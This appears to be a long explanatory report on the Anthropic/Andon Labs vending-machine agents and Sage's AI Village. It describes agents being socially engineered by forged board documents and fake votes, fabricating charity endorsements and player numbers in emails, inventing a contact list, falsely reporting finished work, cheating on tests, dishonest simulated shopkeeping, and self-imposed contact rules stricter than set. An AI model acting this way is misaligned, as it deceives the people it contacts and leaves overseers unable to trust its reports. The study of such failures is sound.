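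It is less clear that the Act would have applied to the engineer's deal. Anthropic says the Act bans contracts of this kind, but the law's text, in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts or onion futures* (2024), covers contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". *Hold the Onions, Please!* (Grinder and Cooper, 2021) also describes a ban on trading on organised exchanges. A private agreement on an office Slack doesn't obviously fall under that, though other rules on private bets about commodity prices might apply. Under the Code, violating the ban is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $5,000.

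Either way, the agents had agreed to an unusual financial contract without asking whether it was legal or what it could cost. Seymour then accepted the objection as readily as it had accepted the proposal, and Anthropic doesn't mention either agent looking up the law. An employee might therefore have been able to cancel a good deal by citing a law that didn't exist.

### The vote and the shoplifters

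Before Seymour took office, Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new chief executive's name. One man proposed "Jimmy Apples" and, according to Petersson, convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had agreed that every Apple employee supported the name. Claudius credited it with 164,000 votes and called the result revolutionary for democracy.

The organisers' accounts of what happened next differ somewhat. In Anthropic's version, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Seymour. Petersson remembers that one man persuaded Claudius the vote was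 about who should be chief executive, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. It isn't clear whether Claudius made the mistake unprompted or somebody deliberately misled it.

The agents' training to be helpful could explain the refunds. It explains the vote less well, because even a helpful election official would need to know who had voted. Claudius accepted a claim about the votes when it could have asked people to vote from their own Slack accounts.

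Claudius handled a report of shoplifting just as badly. An employee said that several people had taken items from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. Then it asked the employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed down and said the plan would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

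Staff also tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. In the onion deal, the vote and the job offer, a person had to notice the mistake and step in. Anthropic's office had many people who understood the experiment and were watching it for fun, and most workplaces would have fewer such people.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

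After several months, employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, and Anthropic looked for new testers. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) describes how the company lent a machine to the technology columnist Joanna Stern and her colleagues at *The Wall Street Journal*. They tested the set-ups from both phases, first Claudius alone and then Claudius with Seymour as its boss.

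Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* summarises the newspaper's account. Claudius started with $1,000, took requests on Slack, and could spend up to $80 on each purchase without approval. The journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock. Wilkins's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* also reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and that the team ended the test after three weeks. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so presumably someone else approved it.

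The reported losses range from hundreds of dollars, in the Slashdot headline, to "more than $1,000 in the red", in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025). Being that far in the red after starting with $1,000 would literally mean a total loss of more than $2,000. Toohey's headline suggests a loss of about $1,000, which would have used up the starting money.

According to the newspaper, a journalist fooled the agents even after Seymour arrived, using a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions. The agents discussed the document, accepted it, and made everything free again.

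This resembles the vote in Anthropic's office. A chief executive can protect a shop from bad deals only if the agents know who holds the job and who can remove them, and in both cases the agents believed whoever told them. Once the shop had a chief executive, the journalists could try to remove it instead of arguing for each free item. A rule that only the organisers could change Seymour's powers, through a channel closed to customers, might have solved this, but making Seymour stricter would not have.

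The newsroom test also suggests that the profits of Anthropic's shops depended partly on customers who had tired of trying to trick them. Those shops were making steady profits by the autumn, but a similar system in the newsroom lost its money within weeks when new people set out to trick it. The comparison is rough because the newsroom shop was new and small, and its customers differed from Anthropic's in other ways besides their enthusiasm.

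Journalists, like Anthropic's employees, are not typical customers. Both groups wanted free things, and a spectacular failure also gave the journalists a better story. So the test is better evidence of how the agents cope with determined opponents than of what would happen in an ordinary office. But Anthropic's staff also broke the system, even though, unlike the journalists, they had an interest in the project and worked alongside the people running it.

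Newer models may be harder to talk into giving things away, but in simulations they have treated customers and suppliers dishonestly. Petersson and Backlund describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In September 2026, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and that Grok 4.7 had written a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

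## How does the AI Village work, and what did its agents achieve?

The agents in the AI Village get a broad goal, such as raising money for charity, and have to work out how to pursue it, whereas Andon Labs gave each of its agents a business to run. The idea for the Village came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop. Kokotajlo approached the non-profit Sage in August 2024. He proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the whole process, according to the *Season 1 Recap* by Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on the project at Sage.

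Sage began with far fewer agents, one shared goal and a live stream on its website, AI Digest. Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, told The Cognitive Revolution in *The AI Village* (2025) that many people are surprised by what current systems can do, and that he wanted to show them. Kokotajlo was more interested in measuring progress. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), where he announced a $100,000 donation, he compared the project to giving successive versions of an image generator the same prompt. The pictures show progress in a way that scores don't, and he hoped the Village would do the same for agents.

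### How the agents see, act and remember

Each agent controls a rented Linux computer and works slowly because it waits for a new screenshot after every action. One agent that took part for a week in June 2026 averaged 54 computer actions an hour, according to AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*. At that pace, a web form with 15 fields takes about half an hour if each field needs a click and some typing. Agents can also type commands directly and get the result as text. Binksmith thought in 2025 that they would often do better that way, but they rarely tried it.

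At this speed, an agent reaches its 40 actions about every 45 minutes and then has to write notes. It adds them to its old notes and condenses the whole text when it gets too long. It can also send a question about the Village's past to another model, which reads the old chat and answers.

Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) how these rewrites lose information. An agent may remember that it checked a document but drop its doubts about the check. Rewriting can also distort a note, as Tekofsky (2026) describes in *More capable AI, less money raised*. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed some forum threads to avoid because the agents there were only talking to themselves. When it later compressed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

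The agents talk to each other in a group chat, which Sage now usually splits into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest. Each agent gets a Google account and a GitHub account for storing code. Some have used their Google accounts to sign up for Twitter, the newsletter site Substack, and Printful, which prints and ships merchandise to order. Sage sets a new goal most Mondays, though in 2025 a goal could last up to four weeks. It also sends perhaps one to four messages a week to steer the agents.

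The Village has grown a great deal since it started:

| Period | Agents | Hours each weekday | Agent-hours each weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Late 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | 40 to 50 |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | More than 60 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 |

Binksmith's cost figure of about $10,000 a month dates from June 2026. Fifteen agents working four hours a day for 21 weekdays make 1,260 agent-hours, so the cost was roughly $8 per agent-hour. The AI Village blog repeated the figure in July, after the working day had doubled to eight hours. At $8 per agent-hour, the August line-up would cost around $36,000 a month, so the published figure is probably out of date.

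### The main results, and who helped

From April to December 2025, Sage set 16 goals for 19 models (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, 2026). Some were playful, such as completing as many computer games as possible or giving each other therapy. Another was to reduce global poverty. The table shows the goals with the clearest outcomes, along with a similar fundraiser from 2026.

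| Goal | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, April to May 2025 | $1,984 | Viewers advised the agents in the chat |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person, May to June 2025 | 23 people came | Viewers advised in the chat, and a volunteer ran the event |
| Sell merchandise, June to July 2025 | About $200 | Viewers could write in the chat for the first part |
| Build an audience on Substack, late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular blog | No open chat, but Village viewers were often the audience |
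| Raise money for charity, spring 2026 | $510 | No open chat |

In the first fundraiser, the agents chose two charities, raising $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. It set up the donation page and a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, and sent a press release. The agents had tried to divide the social media sites among themselves, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a campaign going.

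The agents then chose their own next goal: to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. They wrote an interactive fiction called "Resonance" but failed to book a venue, so they held the event in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A human volunteer they had found through Twitter led the event. Kokotajlo wrote that the agents had plenty of energy but not enough competence, and kept forgetting things.

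For the merchandise contest, each agent opened an online shop. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, while its competitors made about $40. The competitors helped one another, although only one could win. According to AI Digest's timeline, whose summaries are written by an AI model, they later found that they had been selling T-shirts in a single size because they hadn't understood Printful's website.

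Claude Opus 4.5 ran the Substack blog that gained 98 subscribers in a week. The blog had 106 subscribers when Tekofsky reported on it in February 2026, so nearly all its growth came while the agents were working on that goal.

These are real achievements for software that had to navigate the internet on its own, but they depended on people who were already watching. An unknown agent with no live stream might have opened a shop and sold nothing.

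### What $8.27 an hour leaves out

The first fundraiser ran for about 60 hours with four agents, which gives a simple measure of how productive they were:

*$1,984 ÷ (4 × 60) ≈ $8.27 per agent-hour*

AI Digest's timeline gives a running time of 66 hours, which would lower the figure to $7.52 an hour. Either figure looks like a low hourly wage, but it is misleading in several ways.

The fundraiser may have cost more in computing than it brought in, even before counting the time of Sage's staff and of the viewers who helped. Kokotajlo roughly estimated in 2025 that running four agents continuously would cost $400,000 a year, or about $11.42 per agent-hour. At that rate, the fundraiser's 240 agent-hours would cost around $2,740.

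The figure also divides the money equally among the agents, though some contributed much more than others. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers couldn't work out, and Sage replaced it on the 12th day. Sage has since given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. If one agent could have raised the same $1,984 in 60 hours, the figure would be about $33 an hour.

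The amount raised also doesn't show what more agents or more hours would raise. Donors gave largely because they were following an unusual experiment, and running it twice as long would not necessarily have doubled the number of people interested in it. We don't know how much of the money they would have given to charity anyway.

### Why Sage closed the chat to viewers

At first, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Binksmith says the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed this help to make progress. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank the donors by email, because thanking people makes them more likely to give again. It wrote the message but made up the address. A person had to explain that the address wasn't real and that troubleshooting wouldn't help.

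Viewers also distracted the agents, persuading them to watch cat videos, make arcade games, plan a trip to Warsaw, and try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. Sage had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents fell for an elaborate hoax about surging squirrel stocks during the merchandise contest.

Once newer models could work by themselves, Sage closed the chat so it could see what they did without help. The organisers give different dates for this. Binksmith says viewers could write in the chat until August 2025, while Tekofsky says Sage closed it midway through the merchandise contest, which ended in mid-July. She also lists the $200 in merchandise sales among the achievements "with chat closed to humans", but if her date is right, the agents had help for part of that contest, and it isn't clear how many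 of the sales came before the chat closed.

Closing the chat made it easier, though not always possible, to tell which ideas were the agents' own. They could still read the web and receive suggestions by email, and people sometimes helped them when they got stuck. According to the timeline, in August 2025 they spent two days unable to share a working link to an online form until a human found the right one.

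Closing the chat also meant that the agents could no longer ask viewers for help. The AI Village blog reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro started breaking down afterward. It kept misclicking, concluded that its computer was faulty and that it was trapped, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Sage's staff intervened to reassure it. The timing suggests that the viewers had been keeping Gemini on track, but its struggles with its online shop in those weeks may have been the cause instead.

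### Better models, less money

In spring 2026 Sage repeated the fundraiser with the latest models and a similar number of hours. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders as their charity and built several websites, a quiz about the Village, and a promotional video. Tekofsky found this work more impressive than the previous year's, but the agents raised only $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. In early April one agent, posting on a forum as Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), reported that the campaign had $115 from three supporters.

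Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow along. Viewers could no longer chat with the agents, and by 2026 many people used them at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 got barely ten when it ran the account in 2026.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI systems, which had no money to give. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents.

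Another problem, according to Kozobarich, was that the agents worried people wouldn't trust an AI with their money, so they put more effort into building elaborate ways to check where donations went than into finding donors. She adds that they were reluctant to open social media accounts and that Sage's rules restricted their contact with strangers. Sage introduced those rules after the first fundraiser, and they may have reduced donations regardless of how capable the models were.

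The two fundraisers differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. Sage could learn more by running two at once, one with an open chat and one without, though they would compete for the same viewers. The results do show that the money raised is a poor measure of an agent's ability, since by that measure the models of 2026 would be worse at fundraising than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which nobody involved believes.

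Comparisons are fairer between agents that did the same task in the same week. In the Village's chess tournament in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built an online museum about their year, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8. These counts measure speed rather than quality, but they don't depend on how many people were watching.

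### Misclicks, suspensions and robot checks

Many of the agents' failures came from trouble operating a computer rather than from poor strategy. A model that works from screenshots has to give the exact position of a button to click it, and the early models often missed. For this reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in its shop. Agents tended to blame the website and write long bug reports. According to the timeline, during one week in September 2025 they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

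The agents also had recurring trouble sharing files. They often wrote Google Docs for each other but couldn't get the sharing permissions right, although they could have typed the same text into the chat. When Binksmith pointed this out, they banned Google Docs and began writing documents in LibreOffice, which they could not share at all. They did not realise until the 35th day that they each had their own computer.

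Some websites try to keep automated users out. In the first fundraiser, o1 planned to post about the charities on Reddit once it had enough "karma", the points users earn when others like their comments. Reddit suspended it for being a bot before it had earned enough. Its successor, o3, tried the same thing and was also banned, as AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* reports. The Claude models had trouble with the box labelled "I am not a robot" because they refused to tick it.

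An agent that fails to post on Reddit may therefore be unable to write a good post, unable to click the right button, or blocked by the site. Better models should help with the first two problems but not necessarily with the third, and a site has good reasons to block agents that promote things to its users without being asked.

### How the model families differed

Claude models led on nearly every goal in 2025. Tekofsky names only two clear exceptions, a debate contest that o3 won and a chess tournament that DeepSeek-V3.2 won by using the chess program Stockfish to choose its moves. OpenAI's models were more likely to ignore the goal. GPT-5 and o3 could spend weeks on spreadsheets that nobody needed. When Sage asked the agents to elect a leader in January 2026, the GPT agents ran the election's infrastructure instead. Google's Gemini models failed in stranger ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended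 to give up in apparent despair, while Gemini 3 Pro, asked to empty its inbox, archived every email.

Some of these habits changed with newer versions. GPT-5.2 did not share o3's attachment to spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. In 2026, GPT-5.4 took up a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history. The model families also differed in honesty. Claude models exaggerated their successes, which the next section covers. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026) reports that the organisers had not caught a Claude model cheating, whereas o3 cheated on a personality test and GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle.

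The set-up may have favoured Claude. Sage built it from a demonstration that Anthropic had published for its own models, and Binksmith thinks Anthropic trained those models specifically to locate things on a screen. Other models clicked so inaccurately that Sage gave them an extra tool for finding a button's position. So Claude's early lead may partly reflect better clicking rather than better judgement.

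Most models in the Village also have only one copy, and each copy carries months of its own notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded one error after another in its memory, and came to expect the next misclick to be a fault in the system too. A fresh copy might have behaved differently. Sage ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months, using software based on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It seemed about as competent as the first, which is mild evidence that the Village's own software isn't limiting the models much.

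### Smaller ambitions in 2026

The agents of 2025 tended to plan far more than they could do, but a year later the organisers saw nearly the opposite. When Sage asked the 2025 agents to run an experiment on people, they first designed one with 90 conditions that would have required a laboratory, funding and over 200 participants.

In May 2026 Sage asked five of the newest agents to fine-tune a leader for themselves, that is, to train an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) reports that they chose a model so small that it could barely use the Village's tools, and began with 35 training examples, where hundreds or thousands would be normal. On the third day, Sage told them to use the most capable model available. The agents picked Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it on 22 examples.

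The new leader proposed a dashboard of statistics about the Village and directed the other agents for 20 hours over five days, often writing in capital letters. The dashboard worked, although it counted a member of Sage's staff as one of the models. The agents never voted their leader out, although Sage allowed them to do so at any time.

The organisers wondered whether the agents cut corners because their training as assistants taught them to do the minimum a user might be asking for, or because dozens of hours in the Village had changed them. One run isn't enough to tell. But when separate copies of the same models were asked in general terms what makes a good leader, they recommended empowering people rather than micromanaging them. So the agents had not simply applied the views those models express elsewhere.

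Agents that were better at coding still got confused about basic things. While one room built the dashboard, agents in the other spent hours theorizing about why two days of data were missing. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually noticed that the days were a Saturday and a Sunday, according to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5 External Memory System (Exomemory)*. According to the same summary, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 850,000 philosophical "fragments", 200,000 of them in a single day. That is almost 14 a second over a four-hour working day, so a program must have generated most of them.

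By late August 2026, Sage was running 27 agents in the main Village and another 11 in a side Village where people could take part again. The organisers noticed a new kind of caution in the GPT-5.6 agents, which wrote themselves stricter rules about contacting people than Sage had set. One filled its memory with reminders not to bother anyone, even though its goal was to reach out to other AI agents. Sage had tightened its own rules the previous winter, after agents sent strangers unwanted thank-you emails.

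The Village now produces far more material than its small team can read. In June 2026 Sage opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and by late November it was offering grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study them, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*. Recent posts on the site include a study of how DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro persuade other agents, and a guest article that attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's long decline to small problems building up over time.

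## Why did AI Village agents make false claims, and how did these spread?

In October 2025 Sage asked the Village's agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person may be entitled to, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. It turned the tool down twice, yet the agents soon told other charities that Heifer was using it around the world.

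### How two rejections became an endorsement

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) traces the claim to a single misreading. Two people at Heifer had written back, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 understood its rejection correctly, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have read and reviewed the tool. The email said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated, in which case perhaps nobody at Heifer had looked at the tool.

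Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. According to Kozobarich, the supposed validation then went into memory as something to mention in all future emails. Over dozens of messages it grew:

| Agent | What it told other charities | What had happened |
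|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable | Heifer had declined it |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had tested how fast it loaded | o3, another agent, had tested this |
| Sonnet 4.5 | A senior director at Heifer had tested it | Heifer's reply mentioned no test |
| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more charities were joining | No other charity had even replied |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes | The agent invented this |
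| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was "deploying globally" | Opus 4.1 had received a rejection itself |

According to another email that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

Sonnet 4.5's misreading explains why the agents thought Heifer liked the tool, but not where the claims about the senior director and the addiction programmes came from. It also doesn't explain Opus 4.1's emails. That agent saw its notes in every prompt, and they contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof. Both could conceivably be true, since a charity may like a tool and still turn it down, but neither is evidence of a worldwide launch. Tekofsky's best guess is "doublethink", meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

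Accounts of the case have also changed slightly in the retelling. In the 2026 interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky compares the emails to a game of telephone and recalls that Heifer said it had reviewed the tool. She thinks an Opus model misread the reply, but adds that she would have to check. Her written account is more reliable because it quotes Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's timeline, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and got no replies.

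### The puzzle game emails

On 3 November Sage gave the agents a new goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built a copy of *The New York Times*'s Connections and emailed games journalists and podcast hosts about it. Most of the Claude agents described the game accurately at first, but after about five to ten emails they started making things up, even though this time there was no rejection to misread.

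Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 said that many teachers were already using it to warm up their classes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented player numbers and testimonials from nonexistent teachers. Unlike the others, Sonnet 4.5 made a false claim from the start, telling the games channel Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years".

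In the two weeks Tekofsky examined, which covered both campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Sage later told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

The slow start suggests that the agents were partly copying themselves. When an agent writes its tenth email, its prompt contains earlier ones or notes on them. If it wrote in one email that teachers might enjoy the game, it can easily write in the next that they do. Promotional emails also tend to mention happy users, and a model that imitates such emails may mention them even if it has none. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up its player numbers, its chain of thought described them only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which explains their purpose but not their source.

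Sage could test these explanations by having an agent write each email from the same list of facts, without seeing its earlier emails. If copying is the main cause, the tenth email should be about as accurate as the first. If imitation is the main cause, even the first emails should contain false claims, as Sonnet 4.5's did.

Other models sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven and made up endorsements much as the Claude agents had. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky named it the most honest agent in the Village so far. But the Claude agents were often still accurate after seven emails, so it's hard to say whether Gemini would have stayed truthful if it had sent thirty.

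### Invented data that an agent later believes

o3 wrote no promotional emails, but it had its own way of producing falsehoods. In a side Village, Tekofsky gave several models a blank memory and asked them to open a Twitter account. As she explains in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, the Claude models refused or got stuck on a robot check. o3 couldn't open an account either, so it made up a username and password and offered to report those. When asked to build a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it.

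Programmers often use placeholder data and replace it later. An agent in the Village may forget that data is a placeholder because it regularly shortens its own notes. For example, "Could not open an account, using the invented name VillageHelper for now" might be shortened to "Twitter name: VillageHelper". The next session starts from that note, which doesn't show that the name is fake. Tekofsky checked how often models invented data and then forgot they had done so, and found that o3 did this a lot, though she doesn't give the counts.

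Many of o3's false statements favoured o3, which forgetting doesn't explain. While the agents were organising their event in the spring of 2025, viewers pressed them to hold a public vote on whether o3 should remain leader. o3 didn't check the result before announcing that it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. o3 also insisted that it had a phone and could call venues for the team, and that it owned a survey account that belonged to Opus 4.

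If o3 had only been filling gaps with plausible guesses, some of those guesses should have gone against its interests. Tekofsky describes its behaviour as close to "baby's-first-power-seeking", though she doesn't claim that it meant to deceive anyone. But people are more likely to notice and remember a convenient falsehood than a pointless one, so the examples probably make o3's false claims look more self-serving than they were.

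### The 93-person contact list

o3's most expensive invention came during the same event. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made a sign-up form and begun advertising when o3 announced that it had a mailing list of 93 people, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. There was no such list. The other agents took o3 at its word and wrote the list into their own memories.

Tekofsky estimates that each of the four agents lost more than eight hours to the list. They worked two hours a day, so this was over four working days, or at least a sixth of the 48 hours listed in the timeline for the whole goal.

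Once several agents had copied the list into their notes, the copies looked like separate pieces of evidence, although they all came from one message by o3. Correcting o3's notes would have left the other copies in place. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", the models' habit of going along with whatever someone has just said. Kozobarich similarly argues that when several agents reach the same view, their agreement starts to feel like evidence.

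This can make it hard even for the organisers to correct a mistake. Kozobarich describes how the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs recorded them searching for the document and discussing it, but this wasn't evidence that it existed. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

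Beliefs about faulty software spread in the same way. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the two Gemini agents gave their supposed bugs impressive technical names, and that the Claude agents gradually stopped trying tasks they could do. After Binksmith told the agents that most of the bugs were their own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them, but they couldn't be reproduced. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own careful testing, without mentioning Binksmith.

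### Reports of success

Agents also gave false accounts of their own work. During the merchandise contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up Instagram and Google pages for its shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened. When Sage asked the agents to design a set of tests and take them, the same agent claimed to have programmed a controller for a wheeled robot, although it had no robot and had run no tests. Claude Opus 4 said it had completed more than 50 of the tests after doing only a fraction of them.

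In the computer games contest, Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong but never matched a tile. Tekofsky recalls a Claude agent that praised each of its moves and described how the board had changed, although the board on the screen stayed the same. Sage's instructions tell the agents to do things and not just pretend to. Tekofsky says the problem became less common after Sage updated the instructions.

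Some of these false reports have ended up in the Village's public history. The AI-written summaries on the timeline credit Opus 4 with more than 50 tests and Opus 4.1 with finishing a game of mahjong. On the page for the published transcripts, *AI Village dataset* (2026), AI Digest explains that such errors occur because the model that writes the summaries can't see what happened in the agents' computer sessions. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

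Agents outside the Village also make false claims. *Agents of Chaos*, a separate 2026 study of agents with tools and several people to talk to, reports several cases in which an agent said a task was complete when the state of the computer system showed it was not.

### Error, hallucination or lie?

Sonnet 4.5 made an error when it mistook a real rejection from Heifer for a review. The 93-person list was a hallucination, because it was based on nothing real. An agent lies when it says something it treats as false in order to make someone else believe it. Lying is harder to establish, because a confused agent could send the same email as one that knew better.

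In November 2025 Tekofsky looked for the clearest evidence of lying, an agent writing in its chain of thought that it would lie and then doing so. Sage had run 16 models by then, some for hundreds of hours, and hadn't noticed any cases. Tekofsky therefore avoided calling the emails lies, though she thought the models should have known better.

Many of Opus 4.1's claims about Heifer would probably count as lies under the broader test that Andon Labs used in its simulated shops, because the rejection was in the model's context window each time. This test can catch a model that deceives people without writing down a plan. But it also counts a false claim as a lie when the model overlooked one line in a long set of notes, as models sometimes do.

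### What 64 cases in 109,000 can show

The emails led Sage to search more systematically. It reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so, for example by giving a fake web address or reporting an action it had never taken. Sage had missed these clear cases when it watched the agents and read selected transcripts.

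The rate is

*64 ÷ 109,000 ≈ 0.059%*

or about one summary in 1,700. This doesn't mean that the agents deceived people 0.059% of the time. Agents spend much of their day clicking, scrolling and waiting for pages to load, and in most of those steps they have no occasion to deceive anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that only one summary in 100 came from a step in which the agent was reporting a fact to somebody. There would then be 1,090 such steps, and 64 fabrications among them would be a rate of 5.9%.

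The review could also find deception only where the agent's text revealed its intent, and a model can write a misleading message without first stating that it is misleading. Sage was also reading summaries, which may leave things out or add them. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model rewrites the Gemini agents' reasoning before anyone sees it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once congratulated its rivals in the chat while its displayed reasoning called two of them "smug bastards". An outsider can't tell whether Gemini was hiding its resentment or the summarising model had made it up.

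The figure also doesn't measure how often the agents said false things. Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie or exaggerate behind the Claude agents' emails. If that reading is right, the Heifer campaign adds nothing to the 64, even though most of its emails were false. Some of the 64 may be less serious than they sound. An agent that decides to make up a web address as a placeholder has expressed an intent to fabricate, but it may not expect anyone to believe the address is real.

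### Trapped in a computer, or in a simulation

Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs were mostly about its own situation. It published its plea for help during the merchandise contest. It had emailed the help desk first, but ignored the reply. Gemini wrote about the contest in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, where the editors corrected its account. Some of its trouble came from misclicks, but some came from one real fault in its terminal software.

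Gemini also did better than it reported. It wrote that it had been "completely paralyzed" and had only managed to list its T-shirt at the end. According to the editors, its first shop was open 13 days before the contest ended, and the T-shirt was listed five days before the end. Gemini made four sales and a profit of $22.

A year later, Gemini had a more elaborate theory. In a manifesto described in AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026), it claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". It could fit almost anything into this theory. When a web search for firewall tools worked, for example, Gemini concluded that it had found a way around a keyword filter the adversary must have placed on its searches.

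On 22 June 2026 Sage asked all the other agents to help. They talked Gemini out of dismantling its firewall and suggested simple checks, such as downloading a web page and a trial run of a software installation, both of which worked. Gemini then formally withdrew its theory, according to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). AI Village says the recovery took nine minutes, while the summary describes it as taking about three hours, including the time Gemini spent installing and using the software it had wanted.

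Gemini still had the correction in its memory a week later, and it began accepting Sage's goals again. But it kept misclicking and now blamed its misclicks on ordinary bugs. The episode shows that agents can correct each other's false beliefs as well as spread them, at least when someone runs a test instead of consulting other agents' notes.

Other agents have been wrong about themselves. In early 2025, some planned to attend events in person. In late November 2025, Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village, though it had joined almost five weeks earlier. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay about the Village, suggests that Haiku had copied an introduction by Opus 4.5, and that the Claude agents have trouble telling one another apart.

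By the end of 2025, the agents more often assumed that they were in training or being tested. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its chain of thought, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The date was right, but the agent was using the real internet. Kozobarich and Horwitz think the belief probably gets stronger because Gemini 3 models have trouble accepting that time has passed since their training data ended.

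This weakens one of the main reasons for running the Village, which is to see how agents behave in the real world. If an agent believes the charities it emails are simulated, its emails show how it treats people it thinks don't exist. It might be more careless than usual because it thinks nobody could be hurt, or more careful because it expects a grade, so we can't assume its behaviour in the Village looks better or worse than it would otherwise. Its emails still affect the people who receive them, whatever the agent believed.

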